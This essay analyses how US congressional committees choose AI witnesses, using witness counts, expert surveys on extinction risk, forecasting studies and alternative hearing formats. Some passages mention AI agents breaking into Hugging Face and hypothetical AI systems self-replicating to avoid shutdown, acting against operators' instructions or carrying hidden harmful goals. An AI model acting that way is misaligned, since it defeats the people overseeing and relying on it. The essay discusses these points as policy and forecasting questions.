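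Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Huang, who had turned down Warren in June, was due to give House committees a transcribed interview in December, while Republicans still held the chairs. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the interview should not replace a public hearing. Warren had made a similar objection to Schumer's closed forums in 2023.

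The change of control will also give Republicans the minority's rights. They could use a witness seat for a scientist who thinks AGI is far off or for another executive who wants fewer rules. Democrats will have the same choice with more seats, and the panels of 2026 suggest that some of them would rather hear about corporate power than about AGI. Casar's August letter, however, outlines a hearing on rogue AI with chief executives and independent experts as witnesses, and from January he can send it to Jeffries instead of Johnson.

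## Industry dominance and false balance on the panels

Critics have complained repeatedly since 2023 that technology companies fill too many of the witness seats and that the panels give legislators a false picture of what experts believe about AI. Whoever picks the witnesses from January will face both complaints. Counting witnesses helps to test them, but the result depends heavily on who is classed as industry and which experts a panel is supposed to represent.

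### Eight witnesses or thirteen

Leach makes the most detailed case that industry dominated the hearings. She studied the six AI hearings that Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, such as the technology industry, academia, the media or government. She then grouped passages of testimony, most about three lines long, by the ideas they expressed.

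Three ideas recurred in the hearings: AI would bring tremendous benefits, nobody could stop its development, and American companies were building it in line with the country's values. Leach argues that industry witnesses promoted these ideas, senators adopted them, and existing harms such as discrimination and energy use were neglected as a result.

She writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and gives the industry's share as ten of 16, or 63%. But her appendix lists 21 people, and she does not explain the difference. The figure of 16 may come from an earlier count, since the first five hearings had 17 witnesses, ten of whom she codes wholly or partly as industry.

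In a recount from Leach's appendix, the technology industry's share of the 21 witnesses ranges from 38% to 62%, depending on who counts as industry. She codes eight witnesses (38%) as industry only. Adding Marcus and Bengio, whom she codes as both academia and industry, brings the total to ten (48%). Mitchell, the Hugging Face scientist she codes as both ethics research and industry, makes it 11 (52%). If Toner and Saunders also count because of their past roles at OpenAI, the total is 13 (62%).

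The higher totals overstate industry's dominance by counting Marcus and Saunders as industry witnesses, though both came to criticise the companies. Counting only witnesses with current ties to an AI company gives nine (the first eight and Mitchell), or 43%, which is a large share but not an overwhelming one. Another three witnesses represented publishers and broadcasters, which are also businesses but are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their work.

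Leach is more convincing about how senators used the testimony. Altman told them in May 2023 that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. In July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the caveat.

Leach's evidence that senators got these ideas from industry is weaker. She quotes William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke in May 2023, and Dally testified in September. The highest estimate of AI's benefits in her paper comes from Russell, a professor, who valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach selected representative passages and did not count how often each group of witnesses expressed each idea. Her examples show that executives, senators and some academics held similar beliefs, but they do not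 show who persuaded whom.

### Seats by affiliation

Schumer's closed forums had a similar mix overall, but the first leaned more toward industry. Miller calculated that about 60% of its guests, or roughly 13 of 22, were well-known figures from technology companies. Over the first six forums, she counted 44 industry guests out of 108, or 41%, along with nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. If her two counts use the same definition of industry, industry's share of guests at the five later forums was about 36%.

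Before the first forum, Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* described the guests as mainly industry officials with "a sliver of civil society groups". Axios (2023) reported that Schumer told the Senate he had a "balanced and diverse group". Bloomberg Government's description was more accurate for that day, though Schumer's fit the series as a whole better. But the first forum mattered most, because it drew two-thirds of the Senate. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth forum, told Miller she was unhappy that the most visible forum was also unbalanced.

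Miller judged the ninth forum, on national security, to be perhaps the least balanced. Its 21 guests included two civil liberties groups and one trade union, and most of the rest came from technology or defence. More than 70 artists who use generative AI had written to Schumer before the first forum to ask for a voice, and after the second the film-maker Justine Bateman pointed out that only one of the 43 guests so far was an artist.

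The table below covers the main American panels except the New York City Council hearing, where dozens of people spoke. "AI industry" means people who at the time worked for, invested in or represented a company that builds or sells AI. A witness with posts at both a university and a think tank counts under universities. The figures for the first six forums are Miller's.

| Event | Seats | AI industry | Universities | Others |
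|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary, May 2023 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Senate Judiciary, July 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Senate Judiciary, September 2023 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Senate Intelligence, September 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Insight Forums 1 to 6, 2023 | 108 | 44 | 14 | 50 |
| Insight Forum 8, December 2023 | 17 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Senate Judiciary, on journalism | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Senate Judiciary, on election deepfakes | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
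| Senate Judiciary, September 2024 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Senate Commerce, May 2025 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| House China committee, June 2025 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Senate Commerce subcommittee, March 2026 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Sanders's public panel, April 2026 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Senate Banking, June 2026 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Sanders's closed briefing, September 2026 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Industry witnesses filled 19 of the 39 seats (49%) at the 11 official hearings. Their share rose from 10 of 24 (42%) in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats chaired the Senate committees, to 9 of 15 (60%) in 2025 and 2026, under Republican chairs. Cruz's all-executive panel accounts for most of the increase. Without it, the later share is 5 of 11 (45%).

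Universities lost much more, falling from 9 of the 24 seats in the first period to none of the 15 at the four hearings in the second. Think tanks and advocacy groups took the six seats that did not go to industry. Professors appeared instead at Sanders's events, where they had five of the seven places. The hearings counted here are not a random sample, and other committees may have called professors in 2025 and 2026.

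It is hard to say whether 49% is unusual for Congress. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. It found that the mix of witnesses varied between committees and over time, so there is no single normal share for judging a panel on AI. Mclaren's summary of their work, *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, puts partisan incentives first among the factors that influence whom members listen to. A fair test of Cruz's panel would compare it with other Commerce Committee hearings on new technology under chairs of the same party.

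The AI panels were small compared with those in the data from Ban and colleagues, whose totals work out to about ten witnesses per hearing. The 11 AI hearings in the table averaged between three and four. A few very long hearings may have raised the historical average. Even so, each seat matters more on a small panel. If a chair gives two of three seats to companies, only one is left for everyone else.

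### What an affiliation predicts

People at AI companies disagree about the dangers of AI, though critics of industry dominance usually assume that company witnesses will play them down. Altman and Amodei had both warned of catastrophe, and some of their staff have gone further. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). LeCun, who worked for Meta, was far less worried. A committee that reserved one seat for "industry" could have heard from either Hubinger or LeCun.

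In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Their colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company paid her salary. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* noted that Palisade found these people through its own contacts and acknowledged that safety staff were over-represented, so the interviews show that some insiders are very worried but not that most are.

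Academics are just as divided. Bengio and Russell were among the most worried witnesses of 2023, while researchers from the Oxford Internet Institute played down the threat in their evidence to the Lords.

A financial interest does not clearly bias testimony in one direction, because an organisation may gain by exaggerating a danger as well as by playing it down, as the Lords committee noted. Guests at the eighth Insight Forum discussed whether some companies were raising the alarm to win rules that would hold back their rivals. Miller's sources said the room quickly rejected the idea, but people with a financial stake in AI held about a third of the places, so the judgment was not independent. The theory that companies raise the alarm for advantage and the complaint that they deny the risk cannot both explain every company witness's testimony.

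Affiliation seems to predict what witnesses ask for. At the second forum, company representatives concentrated on government funding for research. At the ninth, many urged the government to "make big bets on AI", until Matthew Biggs, a union president, reminded them that this meant billions of taxpayers' dollars. Miller reported that the guests spent little time discussing whether the government should spend more on military AI, or the risks of doing so. A panel dominated by industry can therefore leave out objections to public spending even if its members disagree about extinction risk.

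Company heads may also give earlier dates than other experts. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, cites a panel of AI experts whose median member expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. Altman's forecast of AGI by January 2029 fits that pattern. A committee that hears only from executives will probably get a short timeline, but it cannot infer an executive's p(doom) from who employs them.

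### Two charges of false balance

False balance is easiest to recognise when the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side. If a broadcaster invites one climate scientist and one person who denies that the Earth is warming, viewers may think the question is open. Researchers have no comparable agreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so people with opposite views can accuse the same panel of false balance.

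Some critics think speculation about future AI draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Leach cites the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. She applies it to the companies' promises, but it applies equally well to predictions of extinction. A witness who fears superintelligence relies on arguments about a machine nobody has built, so a committee that seats that witness beside a researcher who has measured discrimination in hiring software may seem to treat a guess as equal to a finding.

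The witness lists offer limited support for this complaint. Two of Blumenthal and Hawley's six hearings, with 8 of the 21 witnesses, were about journalism and election deepfakes. Most senators at the May 2023 hearing preferred to ask about current problems. Discrimination and environmental damage, the harms that most concern Leach, did not get their own hearings in the series, but other present-day harms crowded them out at least as much as human extinction did.

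People who fear a catastrophe object instead that legislators set worried scientists against sceptics with a financial stake in AI, as Russell complained after Schumer's forum. A senator might then give a p(doom) of zero the same weight as one of 20%, without knowing whether many independent researchers would defend zero.

Excluding everyone with a stake would be a poor remedy, because it would keep out Amodei as well as LeCun and the investors. A committee could instead look for a sceptic with no stake in an AI company. Omaar came from a think tank and the Oxford researchers from a university, so such people exist.

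The charges of industry dominance and false balance both assume that some other mix of witnesses would be fair. Where experts have not reached a consensus, an obvious candidate is a mix that matches the distribution of opinion in the field, and measuring that distribution requires a survey.

### What researchers said

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording.

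The group published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. It asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was about 18%. Portfolio reported that across three versions of the question, with 1,489 respondents, 51% put the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more.

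A witness who gives a p(doom) of 10% is therefore close to the middle of this group. It would be misleading to present such a witness as an extremist, or to describe the whole field as expecting disaster. But even a committee that chose its experts at random would often get an unrepresentative panel.

Suppose 40% of experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. Each randomly filled seat then has a 60% chance of going to someone who doesn't. The chance that nobody on a panel of three holds that view is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. For a panel of four, it is 13%. The next table repeats the calculation for the two results from the latest survey and for a panel of ten, roughly the average hearing size in Ban and colleagues' data.

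| Share of experts with the view | Nobody on a panel of 3 | Nobody on a panel of 4 | Nobody on a panel of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (example) | 21.6% | 13.0% | 0.6% |
| 51% (p(doom) of 10% or more) | 11.8% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| 26% (p(doom) of 25% or more) | 40.5% | 30.0% | 4.9% |

One panel without a worried expert is thus weak evidence that the chair was biased. In the 40% example, more than one in five three-person panels would have no worried expert by chance. Two such panels in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so a pattern over several hearings is stronger evidence. Chance can also make experts seem more united than they are. If 51% of experts hold the view, all three witnesses would hold it on about 13% of random panels, and a senator might conclude that everyone agreed, as Blumenthal did about timelines in July 2023.

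Committees want witnesses who know the subject and can explain it, and the parties want people who help their case, so selection is not random. The calculation shows only that three or four witnesses cannot reliably reflect a divided field, even when nobody is trying to tilt the panel. A larger panel would reflect it better but leave less time for each witness, as happened with Schumer's 17 guests.

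### Three fair panels that look different

The same researchers' views would justify quite different witness lists, depending on the committee's question. If the question is whether AI could cause a catastrophe, the 51% figure would support giving about half the seats to people who put the chance at 10% or higher.

AI Impacts' respondents split almost evenly on how fast companies should develop AI. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. A panel with one witness for each view could closely match this split, whereas a panel chosen for its members' fear of extinction probably would not include anyone who wanted AI to speed up. Some respondents may well have had a p(doom) of 10% and still preferred faster progress, for example because they expected AI to cure diseases.

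Choosing witnesses by what worries researchers most would produce a different panel again. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. If seats were allotted in that proportion, witnesses focused on existential risk would get about one in 33.

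These results are consistent. A person can think AI has a 10% chance of ending human control and still worry more about scams, because scams are already happening. But critics of speculation can cite the 3% figure, and people who fear a catastrophe can cite the 51%. A chair who wants a fair panel therefore has to decide which question the panel will address before choosing the witnesses.

The 3% does not mean that Congress should spend only 3% of its attention on extinction, because legislators care about how bad an outcome would be as well as how many experts put it first. In the same AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety. A hearing on how to fund that research could draw on this majority, which includes people with high and low estimates of p(doom).

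### The limits of a survey

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The 51% could be too high or too low, depending on whether worried researchers were more or less likely to reply than others. AI Impacts also thought staff at the leading AI companies were under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The respondents answered 19 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which could have changed some of their minds.

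A survey's wording matters at least as much as its sample. AI Impacts asked when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2042. When it asked about the automation of every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions sound very similar, and the researchers could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Two witnesses could each quote this survey accurately and seem to disagree by decades.

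A survey that used a less demanding definition got much earlier dates. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 22% thought it already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The definition is only one possible reason for the difference, since this was a small online survey conducted almost two years after AI Impacts collected its answers.

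The word "catastrophe" causes the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment as well as weapons and cyberattacks. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a severe hurricane can cause losses that large. A witness could truthfully say that experts see a serious chance of an AI catastrophe within five years, and a senator could easily think this meant human extinction.

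A survey also cannot show who is right. AI Impacts' researchers warned that even experts may forecast an unprecedented event badly. Someone who publishes papers on image recognition may have thought little about how governments would respond to a rogue AI. Asking more respondents does not help if they all rely on the same arguments. For instance, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The models' figure matches the surveyed researchers' median, but the models learned from human-written text, quite possibly including earlier surveys, so a committee should not treat their figure as a second opinion.

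Witnesses' track records would help more. The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions and later measures their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to be useful, but a committee could check which witnesses had been right about nearer-term events.

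A chair could also spend about a minute reading out the main survey results, with their exact wording and response rate, before the witnesses speak. Members would then know that a witness with a p(doom) of zero and one with 50% were both some distance from the median, and could ask each what they think most researchers have missed.

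## Formats that make experts answer one another

Even a panel that exactly matches the spread of expert opinion can leave legislators with no idea why its members disagree. To find out, someone has to ask each expert what would change their forecast, then ask the others to respond to the answer. Members of Congress could do this in an ordinary hearing, but research on how they use their time suggests they often have other goals.

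### How members use their turns

In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), the political scientist Ju Yeon Park studied 12,820 House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016. She counted a statement as grandstanding if the member praised or denounced someone, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass a witness. She put objective descriptions, and questions that sought facts or an expert's opinion, at the other end of her scale.

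Park trained 169 online workers to compare pairs of short passages and pick the one with more grandstanding. She used their choices on 3,000 passages to build a statistical model that scored about a million statements from 0 to 100. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the workers' on 300 passages she had held back. That is good enough to compare averages over many statements, but the scores would be unreliable for judging one senator's question.

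The same members grandstanded more when their party was in the minority, by 0.6 points under divided government and 1.3 points when the other party also held the White House. They scored about 2.5 points higher in powerful committees such as Ways and Means than elsewhere, and 2 points higher in committees on foreign affairs or national security. These differences are modest, since a typical member's score varied by 4.3 points over time. Park thinks members make speeches when they have little power to make law, and chairs, who have more power, grandstanded less.

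Her score is relative, so it does not show how much of a hearing is grandstanding. She also did not compare the five-minute round with other formats, so her results cannot show that longer turns would produce better questions. Taking a position can also be useful. Hirono's criticism of IBM's proposal in May 2023 would probably count as grandstanding, but Montgomery and everyone else learned from it what one senator thought was wrong with the proposal.

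*Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) found more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or how to carry them out. A chair might therefore get better answers about catastrophic risk by asking which test result should stop a company from releasing a model than by asking whether AI will kill everyone. Witnesses would still have to explain their forecasts to answer the question about test results.

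### Eight weeks on one question

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute gave experts far more time to explain themselves than any legislature had. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. In the method, which the researchers called adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and agree in advance on what evidence would change each person's mind.

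The institute chose 11 sceptics from an earlier forecasting tournament, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and given good reasons. Nine were "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on other questions, and two were experts on the subject. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, whom the institute expected to put the chance above 10%. To find them, it started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

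The two groups worked through April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and each participant had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. On these calls, they summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a forecast.

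The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small shift was a response to the news. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the way policymakers were responding to AI.

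### How to score a crux

The participants and the institute came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Most participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes, and four questions got about an hour each. All but one of these questions would have an answer by 2030. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their p(doom) would be if it happened.

The institute's first measure, the value of information, is how much a person can expect the answer to change their own forecast. In the report's example, Alice's p(doom) is 20%, and she sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, her p(doom) will rise to 28%; if not, it will fall to 15.7%. An event that would terrify Alice but she considers almost impossible scores lower, because she does not expect to learn anything from waiting for it.

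The second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer the answer to a question would bring two people. One of the best questions on this measure resembled Alice's. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

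That is a disappointing result for two months' work, but part of the reason is mathematical. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. So someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot coherently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up above 1%. Another reason is the 70-year gap between 2030 and 2100, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that they may have missed better questions.

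Several popular subjects turned out to be weak cruxes. The median participant in each group would learn little from finding out whether AI speeds up American economic growth, whether it can write popular apps by itself, or whether the government requires tests before release. These can be excellent subjects for a hearing, but asking about them is unlikely to reveal why one witness fears extinction and another does not.

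### Learning without converging

The two groups did not converge, but they identified much of what they disagreed about. Nearly all participants in both groups expected powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. A legislator would have been wrong to assume that these sceptics simply doubted the technology.

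They differed much more about what would happen next, and how fast. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought it would be hard to kill everyone, and were more confident that society would respond to danger in time. The groups were much closer on the probability of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

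The two groups also disagreed, more fundamentally, about evidence. Concerned participants gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, such as the claim that a more intelligent species tends to drive others extinct. Sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour before they worried much about it. Knowing this helps a legislature, which can fund tests of dangerous behaviour even if it cannot settle how far to trust a theory.

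By the standard used for the hearings, the disagreement was at least partly reconciled. By the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. But the sample was small, at 22 people, and the institute picked them because they disagreed. Most of the sceptics were forecasters rather than AI researchers, and a panel that included LeCun might have disagreed about something else.

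*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of the team's study. Some forecasts from the institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, can now be checked. Superforecasters there expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'. The experts' smaller error on a mathematics contest does not show that their forecasts about extinction are right.

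How a committee can handle a disagreement between experts depends on what they disagree about. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts disagreements about AI risk into those over definitions, facts, causes and moral views. Staff can remove a conflict over definitions by sending every witness the same definitions, and tests may settle a conflict over facts. Experts need time to argue about causes, such as whether a very capable system would seek power. How much risk to accept is a moral question that legislators have to answer themselves.

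### Longer questions at a round table

Few experts will give a committee 80 hours, but some shorter formats use parts of the method. The House has tried two of them. Norman Ornstein (2020), a veteran observer of Congress, told the House modernization committee that the usual format had become "an anachronism" for hearing from experts. The committee tried a different format on 17 June 2021.

Derek Kilmer, the Washington Democrat who chaired the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, complained that members normally sat in rows divided by party, staring at the backs of one another's heads, and that the five-minute rule cut off interesting exchanges. He had everyone sit where they could see each other. The committee's *Building a More Civil and Collaborative Culture in Congress* (2022) records that he used the extended questioning rule to allow an hour for each of the two witnesses,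 then pooled the time into a two-hour conversation. Members could still claim their own five minutes afterwards.

Kilmer also gave the witnesses five extra minutes, after their opening statements, to respond to each other. This may be the most useful change for the time it takes. Giving five minutes to each witness on a panel of four would add only 20 minutes to a hearing. With that time, Marcus would not have had to wonder whether he was "allowed" to point out that Altman had avoided a question.

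Extended questioning needs a committee rule or a motion, and Kilmer could pool the hours only because no member objected. He thought a subcommittee's chair and senior minority member could often arrange this between themselves. The main drawback is the demand on members' time. Seven attended that day, so two hours gave each about 17 minutes, but with 20 members each would get six. More time also does not guarantee better questions. The Lords had no five-minute limit, but their chair still moved on before anyone asked Blunsom for a date.

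The committee kept its round table and, according to a later U.S. House of Representatives transcript, had gone back to the raised dais only once in more than a year, because of technical problems. At another hearing, according to the House record, it allowed up to 30 minutes of shared questioning per witness. Its successor kept the round table and mixed the parties' seats, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Modernization in the 118th Congress*. Rearranging the seating costs almost nothing, though a large committee may not fit around a table.

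It is harder to say how much the new format improved the discussion, because the committee had equal numbers from both parties and its subject, how Congress works, wins few votes. The witnesses in June 2021 were also hardly opponents, since Molly Reynolds began by building on two of the other witness's points. Casey Burgat suggested in testimony that researchers could compare such hearings with ordinary ones. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) now gives them plenty of material, with records of 32,697 congressional hearings.

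### Borrowing from the courts

Courts have more practice than legislatures in handling experts who contradict each other. Judges in Australia, England and Wales can have opposing experts give evidence together, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The judge works through a list of disputed points, asks each expert for a view, and lets the experts comment on each other's answers and ask their own questions.

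A committee chair could question Bengio and LeCun together, as judges sometimes do with opposing experts, working from a list of their disagreements. Staff would need a few days to draw up the list, and members would have to postpone their own turns. The witnesses would also have to agree to the format, because most of them testify voluntarily. A fluent speaker can beat a careful one this way, so the chair has to know the subject well enough to notice. Judges are also neutral and have to reach a decision, while a chair may have a bill to promote. In English courts, an expert witness's duty to the court overrides any duty to the side that is paying. A company's head of policy must tell Congress the truth but isn't expected to be impartial.

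English judges can also order the experts to meet before the trial and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they disagree on and why. What they say at the meeting is normally not mentioned at the trial, so an expert can concede a weak point without being cross-examined about it later. A joint statement from Russell and Blunsom would have given the Lords something firmer to cite than two answers to a question about large language models.

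Writing a joint statement takes the witnesses several hours, and both must consent to the text, which a committee cannot compel even though it can subpoena them. They may settle on something vague, as Schumer's guests did when they all agreed that government had a role, and a company's lawyers may prefer vague wording. Staff could guard against this by asking each expert to revise a summary of the other's position until the other accepts it. The institute's participants described their opponents' arguments well, but they had eight weeks.

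Questions for the record are the easiest option. After a hearing, any member can send two opposed witnesses the same question, then send each the other's answer and ask for a reply. The second exchange works only if the committee keeps the record open. Company staff also have weeks to draft a safe answer, like the paragraph Altman sent to both Durbin and Kennedy in 2023.

### Three questions, sent in advance

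A committee could avoid much of this by sending the questions before the hearing. Suppose it invites two researchers with no stake in an AI company. One puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by 2100 at 20%, and the other puts it at 1%. Four weeks ahead, staff send both of them three questions and settle the wording with them:

1. By 31 December 2028, will a US or UK government testing body report that an AI model, with no human help, copied itself to outside computers and kept running for a week while testers tried to shut it down?
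2. By 31 December 2029, will an official investigation in either country find that an AI system caused at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage while acting against its operator's instructions?
3. By 31 December 2030, will a safety team correctly sort at least 18 of 20 models in a blind test, after independent researchers have given half of them a hidden harmful goal?

The first question is based on the crux that mattered to both groups in the institute's study. The second is aimed at sceptics, who wanted to see real harm, and the third at worried experts, whose best cruxes tended to concern research on controlling AI. Each witness estimates the chance that the answer is yes, then gives one p(doom) assuming a yes and another assuming a no. The institute recommended an hour per question for its detailed forecasts, so the three questions would take each witness three hours. The answers below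 are invented.

| Question | Worried witness: chance of yes | Worried witness: p(doom) if yes / if no | Sceptic: chance of yes | Sceptic: p(doom) if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoids shutdown | 50% | 22% / 18% | 10% | 5.5% / 0.5% |
| 2. Causes a disaster | 30% | 20% / 20% | 5% | 10.5% / 0.5% |
| 3. Hidden goals found | 25% | 8% / 24% | 40% | 1% / 1% |

An aide can check each witness's figures before the hearing and send back any that are inconsistent. On the first question, for example, the sceptic has a 10% chance of moving to 5.5% and a 90% chance of moving to 0.5%. The weighted average is 0.55% + 0.45%, or 1%, which matches the sceptic's overall p(doom).

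The gap between the witnesses is now 19 percentage points. It would shrink to 16.5 if the answer to the first question were yes and to 17.5 if it were no, so the test is worth paying for either way. Congress could also write a law that brings in stricter rules if the answer is yes, and the sceptic might well support it.

The chair could ask about the other two rows. A disaster would make the sceptic ten times more worried but would not change the other witness's level of worry. Perhaps the worried witness expects companies to carry on regardless, and the sceptic could explain why governments would step in. On the third question, a method for finding hidden goals would not change the sceptic's view, possibly because they doubt that dangerous models will form such goals by accident. If so, the members have found a cause of the disagreement and can ask both witnesses what evidence there is on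 that point.

Two five-minute opening statements and 20 minutes on each of the three questions would take 70 minutes. A two-hour hearing would have 50 minutes left, enough for ten members to question the witnesses for the usual five minutes each. In the House, the hour on the three questions would fit the extended questioning rule. The chair would be wise to let the minority choose one of the two witnesses.

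Rosenberg and colleagues warn that two people who answer yes to the same question may still picture very different events. A worried expert imagines an AI holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines something that meets the definition only on a technicality. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, witnesses could have argued about whether the agents had defied their instructions or followed them too literally. Staff should therefore name in advance the person or body that will decide whether an event meets the definition.

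Some witnesses will refuse to give numbers, as OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer did in New York. The chair can then ask whether each event would make them more worried, less worried or neither, and why.
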